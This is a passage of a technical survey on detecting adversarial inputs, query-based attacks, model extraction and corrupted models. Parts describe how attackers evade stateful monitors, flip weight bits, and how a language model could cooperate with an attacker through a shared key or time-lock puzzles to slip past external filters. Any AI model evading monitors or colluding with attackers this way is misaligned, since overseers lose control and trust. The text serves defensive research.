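$$R^{\epsilon}_{det}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{g(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big].$$

The system fails on an input if it rejects or mislabels the clean image, or if it accepts an altered version and mislabels it. It can reject any altered image without error. Rejecting clean images has to count as failure because otherwise a system that rejected everything would never fail.

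### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr's main theorem is that a detector with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier with robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier first runs the detector on the image. If the detector accepts it, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If there is none, it guesses.

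Suppose the detector is robust on a picture $x$ of a 30 sign for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value, and an attacker moves the values by up to 4 steps to get $\hat{x}$. The classifier then answers "30", for these reasons:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, it must label it "30", because $\hat{x}$ lies within 8 steps of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find at least one accepted image, because $x$ itself lies within 4 steps of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.
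3. The search may find a different accepted image, $x'$. But $x'$ is at most 4 steps from $\hat{x}$, which is at most 4 steps from $x$, so $x'$ is at most 8 steps from $x$ and the detector must label it "30" too.

The last step uses the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x')$, which holds for every metric. The classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at $\epsilon$. It also classifies at least as many clean images correctly as the detector does, because it copies the detector's answer whenever there is one.

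The search makes the classifier unusable. Even if each number in a CIFAR-10 image can take only nine values, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates. Faster search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted image when the detector is a deep neural network. However, the construction needs no new training data because it uses the finished detector as it is.

Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits can't turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. If the sender sent 000, this corrects one error (001 becomes 000) but not two (011 becomes 111). In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's analogy, clean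 images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the errors.

### Building a detector from a classifier

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector runs the classifier on the image and rejects the image if any other image within $\epsilon/2$ gets a different label. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 30 sign by up to $\epsilon$ so that the classifier labels it "80". The image halfway between the original and the altered one is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Because the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$, it labels the halfway image "30", so the detector finds a different label and rejects the altered image.

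Tramèr states the converse for every metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and some metrics don't guarantee that one exists. Such a point does exist under the Euclidean and per-pixel distances if pixel values can vary continuously.

A detector built this way also rejects clean images that lie close to the decision boundary. It classifies a clean image correctly only if the original classifier is robust on that image, so a classifier with 70 per cent robust accuracy gives a detector that rejects or misclassifies 30 per cent of clean images. The construction in the other direction does not have this drawback.

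With unlimited computing time, detecting attacks at distance $\epsilon$ is as hard as classifying correctly at $\epsilon/2$. Letting a defence reject inputs can therefore at most double the distance it covers.

### What published detectors implied

For their CIFAR-10 detector, Miller and colleagues claimed results that amount to 75 per cent robust accuracy with rejection at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30 per cent. So either Miller and colleagues had made a large advance in robust classification without reporting it, or their claim was wrong.

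Tramèr made the same comparison for 14 published detectors. Few of them reported robust risk directly, so he estimated a lower limit on the robust accuracy they claimed:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} \ \ge\ 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - R,$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20, 19 and 5 per cent on CIFAR-10, which gives at least 56 per cent. The best classifier at half the distance had 10 per cent.

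The table lists some of the comparisons. It includes several detectors from the previous section, along with Miller's and others by Lee and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yu and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Claimed distance $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | 4.2 (Euclidean) | 99% | 72% |
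| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (per value) | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (per value) | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (per value) | 76% | 30% |
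| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 (per value) | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. Three of these classifiers would beat the state of the art by only two, four and seven percentage points, though Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond it. The real margins may be larger, because the formula counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error.

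Designers made these implausible claims mainly because most of them had tested only against fixed attacks, a weakness Carlini and Wagner had already pointed out in 2017.

The comparison can expose only implausibly good claims, so a claim that passes can still be false. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, but an adaptive attack had already defeated it in 2020.

Mathematically proven results fit the theorem well. Zhang and colleagues proved a robust accuracy of 39 per cent for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a distance of 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39 per cent at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast detector with a proven 37 per cent at 8/255. At twice these distances, the figures were 33 per cent for classification and 32 per cent for detection. Two pairs of numbers are not much evidence, and Tramèr adds that the theorem is less informative here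 because unlimited computing clearly helps to prove robustness, since a computer could in principle check every image within the allowed distance.

### The same claims against the classifiers of 2026

Robust classifiers have improved slowly. In late 2020, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, the standard ranking, was 65.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a record of 71.1 per cent, held by a model from 2023. That model was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, according to a copy of the RobustBench ranking on Carlini's website.

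The detector by Lee and colleagues would still imply a breakthrough. A classifier with 81 per cent robust accuracy at 10/255 would be at least as accurate at the smaller distance of 8/255, where the record is ten points lower. The 30 per cent in the Miller example is harder to update, because RobustBench ranks Euclidean robustness at a distance of 0.5, not the 1.45 in that example. Few developers have had a reason to optimise for 1.45, so 30 per cent may have understated what was possible even in 2022.

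On ImageNet, progress has been faster. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier with 71 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. It has about a billion parameters, and its training used about five billion examples. It still falls short of the 76 per cent at 5/255 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied. But it exceeds the 68 per cent at 1/255 that another detector in Tramèr's comparison implied, when the best classifier at the time reached 55 per cent. The newer classifier used much more training data, which agrees with Tramèr's view of what limits robustness.

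### Would unlimited computing help?

The theorem gives reason to doubt detection claims only if a slow robust classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. If enough computation at inference could make any classifier robust, a detector that implied the existence of a slow robust classifier would not be surprising.

Tramèr says it is an open question whether more computing power would make classifiers much more robust, but gives several reasons to doubt it. Other researchers had proved that, for one artificial classification task, more robustness requires more data, whatever the computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones. The classifier in the theorem gets unlimited computing power only after training, which would probably help less than having it during training.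 For some artificial tasks, robust classification is possible but computationally hard. Tramèr argues that this is not true of ordinary images, because human vision copes with small changes and must do so efficiently.

Reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, have since provided evidence on the other side. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while an attacker tried to mislead them. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring inserted text meant to make them answer 42. In another, they had to answer questions using web pages that contained planted instructions. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against the attacks. Longer reasoning helped much less reliably against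 requests for harmful information, where it is often unclear whether an answer breaks the rules, and attackers kept finding loopholes.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this benefit for smaller open models but found that it reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computing helps most in models that are already robust, including against white-box attacks on images. The proposed explanation is that reasoning can help resist an attack only if the attacked input still resembles the model's training data.

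Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that computing at inference can help a defence. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a defence that computes after seeing the input withstands attackers who can defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The task is generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers, and they built it for the proof. They also cite experiments by Croce and colleagues in 2022 on image classifiers that adapt to each input. Under adaptive attack, none of those defences beat fixed classifiers, and all of them needed more computation at inference.

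The premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, at least for language models. It still looks reasonable for image classifiers, since none of this work shows extra computation alone raising robust accuracy from about 30 per cent to 75 per cent.

### Attacks that do not fit a metric

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches have no such distance. Researchers usually measure a patch by its number of adjoining pixels. Suppose a detector withstands any single patch of 50 pixels, and an attacker puts a patch of 25 pixels on one corner of a stop sign. The classifier in the theorem would search all images that differ from the attacked one by another patch of 25 pixels. Some of these have the second patch in the opposite corner, so they differ from the original by two separate patches. The detector's guarantee does not cover such images, so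 the detector might accept one with a wrong label, and the classifier would then return that label.

Counting all changed pixels, wherever they are, would give a proper metric, so the theorem would apply. But an attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the image is stronger than one limited to a patch. Whether detecting patches is easier than classifying correctly despite them is therefore an open question, as Tramèr notes. The question matters for road signs, where a sticker is a more practical attack than a faint change to every pixel.

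### Is the worst case the right measure?

Tramèr interprets a detector's result against fixed attacks as an estimate of its worst-case performance. If a paper claims only to detect those attacks, the detector's designer can fairly object that the theorem does not cast doubt on that claim, because catching 95 per cent of the images from one attack program implies nothing about robust classification. However, such a paper gives no assurance against an adaptive attacker.

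Another objection is that the definition of robust risk with rejection is too lenient. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that it never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, even when the change is so small that the classifier could easily have classified the image correctly. Yet if a car's software rejects a slightly altered "60" sign, a human may have to step in. Chen and colleagues examined a detector for handwritten digits that rejected only 1.8 per cent of clean images and had 75.5 per cent robust accuracy with rejection at a per-pixel distance of 0.4. But for 99.3 per cent of test images, it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less per pixel.

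Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than a share $\alpha$ of the budget. They build a detector from a classifier by rejecting images near the decision boundary, as in Tramèr's converse, but they can vary the width of the rejected zone. With the best width, the classifier needs to be robust at

$$\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

for the detector to be equally robust at $\epsilon$. If rejection is free for every altered image, $\alpha$ is zero and $\epsilon'$ is half the budget, as Tramèr found. If the system must cope with changes of up to half the budget, $\epsilon'$ is three quarters of it. At $\alpha = 1$, rejection has no advantage left. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, so a realistic cost for needless alarms makes detection harder than Tramèr's theorem suggests.

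### Limits on filters for language models

The theorem about images ignores computing time, but a more recent result about language models depends on it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that try to block harmful prompts before they reach a model. They prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

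The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues also show, under weaker assumptions, that even filters with much more time fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

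For filters that read the output, they prove that a model can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from a harmless model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof again assumes time-lock puzzles. It also assumes that harm is hard to recognise, so the result would not apply if a filter could easily judge whether a text is harmful.

These theorems prove that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that filters fail on any model in use, or how often. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is best understood as meaning that such filters cannot guarantee safety. The theorems also cover only filters without full access to the model's weights and architecture, so they don't rule out detection by a monitor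 that reads the model's activations while the model processes the hidden instruction.

### What practical monitors can still do

Tramèr's theorem still allows a detector to do as well against perturbations of 8/255 as the best classifiers do at 4/255. In 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had 79 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. A detector that matched this at 8/255 and ran quickly would be an advance, because the detector in Tramèr's converse is too slow to use.

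Some recent claims stay within this limit. Yun and colleagues reported 21 to 34 per cent survival for their layer-inconsistency detector, far below 79 per cent. They reported 93 to 94 per cent when the detector was combined with an adversarially trained classifier, but that figure excludes images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of clean images, multiplying that accuracy by the reported survival and subtracting the 5 per cent of false positives gives about 79 per cent, so the claim is plausible.

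The theorem also assumes a detector that is fixed in advance and judges one image at a time. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender see a whole batch of unlabelled, possibly attacked images before choosing a model. In theory, adding the option to reject to such a defence triples the size of the changes it can withstand, but the proof does not guarantee that the method will find a suitable model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a practical version reached 73.9 per cent at 8/255, which the paper compares with 66.6 per cent for the best ordinary classifier without a reject option at the same distance. Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing it with the 79 per cent at 4/255 instead, so it is not clear how much the batch contributed.

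The theorem also does not limit monitors that use information from outside the image, such as a second sensor or the same user's earlier queries.

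## Monitoring the history of queries

An attacker without a model's weights cannot calculate how each pixel affects the model's error, and has to estimate it by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers. The service running the model can record these queries, and a monitor can search them for signs of an attack in progress. Researchers call this stateful detection because the monitor keeps information from one query to the next.

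Actual attacks use fewer queries than testing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image separately, which would take thousands for one step. Some estimate a useful direction from a sample of random changes. Others start from a picture that already gets the wrong answer and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping the answer wrong. Either way, the finished picture has to lie within the perturbation budget of the original, so the attacker sends many near-copies. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared three attacks on ImageNet with ordinary use and found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

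### One history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector that uses this pattern to catch attackers making adversarial images. It processes each query as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a network trained to give similar pictures similar codes, turns the picture into 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 closest codes among the same account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new code.
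3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the service closes the account and deletes its history.
4. Otherwise, the detector adds the new code to the history.

The threshold is set so that 0.1 per cent of the training images would trigger an alarm if someone sent them in random order.

One existing attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms, and another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both triggered one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate the detector can produce, because it needs 50 earlier queries to compare with and starts again after each alarm. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector by disguising each query. Their best attempt succeeded 76 per cent of the time and still triggered 97 alarms, so the attacker would have used about 97 accounts.

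The history is cheap to store. Each code takes up 512 bytes, so 100 hours of queries from a customer sending 1,800 a minute would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month to store. Chen and colleagues estimate that, if the service keeps the last 10,000 queries, avoiding every alarm from a single account would raise the price of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500.

Account bans hinder attackers only if new accounts are hard to get. Li and colleagues tested attackers who switched to another account after each ban and continued the attack, and 78 to 100 per cent of them succeeded. The detector flagged one in 51 of their queries, or just under 2 per cent.

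### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts. To do this quickly, it reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 numbers. It rejects every query it flags but does not ban anyone.

A miniature version with eight pixel values shows how the matching works. Suppose the first picture has the values 120, 130, 60, 70, 210, 220, 30 and 48. Blacklight rounds them down to steps of 50, which gives 2, 2, 1, 1, 4, 4, 0 and 0. It then slides a window along the row, here three values wide, and passes the contents of each window through a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The fingerprint consists of the highest hashes, here the top four. The second picture below is the first with every value raised by 2, and the hash values are invented:

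| Picture | Rounded values | Hashes of the six windows | Fingerprint | Matches with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 2 1 1 4 4 0 0 | 71, 18, 93, 40, 65, 27 | 93, 71, 65, 40 | |
| Altered | 2 2 1 1 4 4 0 1 | 71, 18, 93, 40, 65, 52 | 93, 71, 65, 52 | 3 |
| Unrelated | 0 1 3 4 3 0 1 2 | 12, 88, 54, 79, 33, 61 | 88, 79, 61, 54 | 0 |

If an alarm requires more than half of the hashes to match, the altered picture triggers one and the unrelated picture doesn't. The real version typically uses windows of 20 values, which gives 3,053 windows for a CIFAR-10 image, and raises an alarm when more than 25 of the 50 hashes match. It also mixes a secret random number (a salt) into every hash, so attackers who know the method still cannot compute the fingerprints.

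A fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes at 32 bytes per hash, so a million of them take up 1.6 gigabytes. Li and colleagues took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million stored originals, but a few milliseconds to search 100,000 fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggest deleting the fingerprints every day or two. An attacker could wait for each deletion before continuing, but the fastest attack would then need 1,092 deletions, which would take three years if they happened daily.

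Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within seven queries. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The absence of successful attacks means little for handwritten digits, because four of the five attacks usually failed to finish within this limit even without a defence. They also removed queries from recorded attacks to imitate more efficient ones. Blacklight still detected at least 89 per cent of each kind of attack when 50 queries remained, and between 31 and 100 per cent when ten remained.

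Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1 per cent on the standard test images, but those are nearly all different photographs. Real users send copies or near-copies when they upload a popular picture, retry a failed upload or connect a fixed camera. If 1 per cent of the harmless pictures on a service with a million inputs a day were near-copies of earlier ones, Blacklight would wrongly reject about 10,000 a day. These errors are more likely with a shared history than with separate ones, because two strangers can send the same picture.

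Later re-evaluations found stateful detectors less secure than the original tests suggested. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report that adaptive attackers have evaded several such detectors, and report evading Blacklight themselves. A stricter similarity threshold is only a partial solution, because catching more attack queries also means flagging more harmless ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derive upper limits on the detection rate.

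### Adding the model's confidence

Lee and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with a two-phase detector. The first phase groups similar queries, using fingerprints with extra randomness in the rounding, and deliberately includes many harmless ones. The second phase checks each group of at least 15 queries for a trend in the model's confidence scores, also called soft labels. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so confidence in the original class should shift gradually, whereas on harmless near-copies it should fluctuate at random.

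The detector checks for a trend with the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly values in a series depend on the ones before them. With $n$ queries and $\rho_k$ for the correlation between scores $k$ places apart, the statistic is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}.$$

For 15 queries, comparing only neighbouring scores ($m=1$), a correlation of 0.6 gives $Q = 6.6$. $Q$ would exceed that value by chance about 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives $Q = 1.6$, which $Q$ would exceed by chance 20 per cent of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5 per cent, so it would do so for the first correlation but not the second.

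In one experiment, Lee and colleagues ran the detectors on 100 sequences of each of four types, with 50 queries per sequence. These are the numbers flagged on ImageNet:

| Detector | Attacks | Random images | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-phase detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

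The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The paper reports 28 per cent accuracy for default Blacklight on ImageNet, but these counts give 52.5 per cent. The two-phase detector's perfect score is also slightly surprising, because its second phase should flag about five of the 200 harmless near-copy sequences by chance, unless the first phase had already let many of them pass.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed queries from five attacks with ordinary images and camera stills. The two-phase detector caught practically all of the attack queries. On ImageNet, 6 per cent of its flags were false, compared with 42 per cent for default Blacklight. The paper calls this share the false-positive rate, but the share depends on how common attacks are and would be much higher on a service where they are rare. Lee and colleagues also shuffled the camera stills, which removes gradual changes such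 as fading daylight. The sequences in the table used successive frames, which is a fairer test, but 50 frames may be too few for the light to change much.

Lee and colleagues claim that their detector withstands adaptive attackers. They tested two attacks on 20 images from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. On ImageNet the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35 and 55 per cent of the time, but on CIFAR-10 they failed against Blacklight too. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks might succeed with more queries. The adaptive attacks also targeted only the first phase, so they don't show how well the confidence test works against an attacker who knows about it.

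### Attacks with little or no history

An attacker who prepares an adversarial image on another model needs no practice queries on the target. Chen and colleagues made such images on one CIFAR-10 network and sent them to another trained on the same data. Between 59 and 74 per cent caused some error, and 19 per cent produced the specific wrong class the attacker wanted. Adversarial training against several other networks cut these figures to 14–16 per cent and 1 per cent, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining this training with their detector.

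An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture can send unrelated photographs until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier is right 92 per cent of the time, this takes about 13 attempts on average, and a monitor that checks for similar queries will find none.

Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts. The detector with separate histories cannot raise an alarm before an account's 51st query, so the 13,400-query attack that otherwise triggered 97 alarms would trigger none if it were split evenly among 268 accounts. A shared history removes this advantage, and *AdvQDet* (2024), a paper on a later stateful detector, accordingly describes Blacklight as robust to attackers with many accounts. But a shared history covers only one operator's records, so if several companies host the same model, each sees only part of an attack split among them unless they share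 data.

### Copying a model through its interface

Model extraction also requires many queries, but they need not be near-copies of each other, so a monitor has to look for a different pattern.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines the distribution of distances between one client's queries. For each new picture, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier picture that the model put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal curve. The extraction attacks of the time started from a few natural pictures and altered them in steps of fixed size to generate artificial ones. This produced many nearly identical distances.

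After 100 queries, PRADA starts to apply the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of values fits a normal curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in ascending order, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $a_i$ are fixed constants. A perfect fit gives a $W$ close to 1. For example, the five distances 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 give 0.99, whereas 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 give 0.55. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

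On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. Early detection did not prevent all of the theft, because the best attack could use its first 100 natural pictures alone to train a copy that agreed with the original on 83 per cent of test images.

PRADA had more difficulty with road signs, where a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four, but caused many false alarms when the queries imitated a car approaching a sign and photographing it repeatedly. Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. PRADA also stores pictures rather than short fingerprints, which takes about 30 megabytes for a client who sends 6,000 road-sign queries, or 300 gigabytes for 10,000 such clients.

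Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker could hide the pattern by adding at least three to ten irrelevant queries for every useful one. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA's test is insensitive to several later extraction methods even without these extra queries, including one that queries the model with ordinary pictures from another dataset.

### Large-scale copying of language models

Developers of language models call this kind of copying distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000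 to DeepSeek.

The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual. Anthropic describes signals visible only across accounts: tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, a concentration on a few valuable skills such as coding, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It looks for these patterns with classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that detect coordination between accounts. It identified the companies from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and says that nearly half of that traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

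The distillers also tried to blend in. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI described a similar problem in a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, accuses Chinese companies of using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around access restrictions.

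Anthropic's February report gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns Anthropic missed or how many legitimate customers it flagged. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before an answer. These restrictions can protect the model even when the monitor misses an account, but the reported reduction presumably covers only the distillers that Anthropic has identified.

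## Detecting a corrupted or substituted model

The monitors described so far check inputs and queries for problems, and assume that the model is still the one its developers tested. But a memory fault or an attacker can alter the weights after release, somebody can plant a backdoor during training, or a company that sells access to one model can run a different one. The model may then give a wrong answer to an ordinary input.

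### What hashes, signatures and attestation prove

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string that, in practice, no other file shares. If the hash of a weights file matches the published value, the file is identical to the published one. A digital signature also shows who signed the file, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the hash and anyone can check the signature. Hardware attestation applies these checks to a running system. A protected area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment, hashes the software and weights loaded into it, and the chip signs the result so that a remote customer can check it.

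| Check | Weights altered in memory | Backdoor from training | Different model served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature of the file | Misses changes after loading | Misses it | Doesn't show a remote customer what is running |
| Repeated hashing of weights in memory | Detects changes | Misses it | Only the operator can run it |
| Hardware attestation at loading | Misses later changes | Misses it | Detects it, if the customer knows the correct hash |

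All three checks compare the weights with a reference. If the reference contains a backdoor, the backdoored model passes.

### Weights altered in memory

*SANAI* (2026) reviews attacks in which a few well-chosen bit flips can ruin a network, including a language model. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated such faults in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, where a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction. This can slow machine-learning tasks by up to 10 per cent, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

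Error-correcting memory uses extra check bits to repair single bit flips and detect double flips, but it is unreliable beyond that, as BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains. In August 2026, researchers at the same university defeated this protection on four Nvidia workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

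Software can also check the weights while the model runs. Sateesan and Dushku describe a method called RADAR, which computes a checksum for each group of weights, compares it with a stored value and sets the group to zero if the two differ. A plain sum would miss changes that cancel out. For example, the weights 12, −5 and 7 still add up to 14 if an attacker raises the first by 8 and lowers the last by 8. RADAR masks and interleaves the weights before computing the checksums, which makes such changes harder to arrange. Another method, HASHTAG, saves time by hashing only the most vulnerable layers.

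These checks also raise an alarm for harmless bit flips. On a satellite, where reloading a model is difficult, an operator may prefer an alarm only when the model's behaviour changes.

### Monitoring behaviour with TERMon

TERMon, the hardware monitor that Sateesan and Dushku developed, raises such an alarm. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 600,000 weights and 84 per cent accuracy. For each image, TERMon takes eight measurements:

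- the mean and standard deviation of the input values;
- the mean activation in the first layer, and the share of its activations that are zero;
- the largest activation in the first of the two fully connected layers near the output;
- the top confidence score, its lead over the second, and the entropy of all the scores, which is higher when they are more evenly spread.

Each measurement has a normal range for each class. For measurement $j$ and predicted class $c$, the range runs between two quantiles of the values from 50,000 clean training images:

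$$[\ell_{c,j},\, h_{c,j}] = \big[\,Q_{\alpha/2d},\; Q_{1-\alpha/2d}\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-positive budget of 1 per cent and $d$ is 8, so 0.0625 per cent of the values lie beyond each end, or only about three of the roughly 5,000 images per class. TERMon flags an image if any measurement falls outside the range for the class that the model predicted. Even with so few images beyond each end, it flagged 1.03 per cent of 8,000 clean test images, close to the target.

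Sateesan and Dushku then flipped random bits in the weights. They ran three series, each adding up to 500 flips, and tested the model at six points in each. For weights stored as 32-bit numbers, the 18 corrupted models fell into two clear groups:

| Loss of accuracy | Models | Inferences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 percentage points | 8 | 1.0–1.1% |
| 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points | 10 | 66.5–100%, mean 88.1% |

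The number of flips mattered less than which bits flipped. In one series, ten flips lowered accuracy by 72.7 points, while in another, 200 flips did not lower it at all. Three of the ten harmful cases come from the same series, after 50, 100 and 200 flips. They have the same loss of accuracy and almost the same flag rate, so the same fault probably explains all three, and the ten cases should not be counted as ten independent tests.

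With 8-bit floating-point weights, five of the 18 models lost 73.8 points each, and TERMon flagged every inference. In all five, the bit flips had produced a weight with the value "not a number", which a much simpler check could find. Puzzlingly, a model that had collapsed after 100 flips worked normally after 200, although the flips should have accumulated.

As explained earlier, TERMon raises an alarm when at least two of the last three inferences carry a flag, which has a probability of $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$ at a flag rate of $p$. For a healthy model, this is about 0.0003. For the harmful corruption with the lowest flag rate, it is

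$$3(0.665)^2(0.335) + 0.665^3 \approx 0.74.$$

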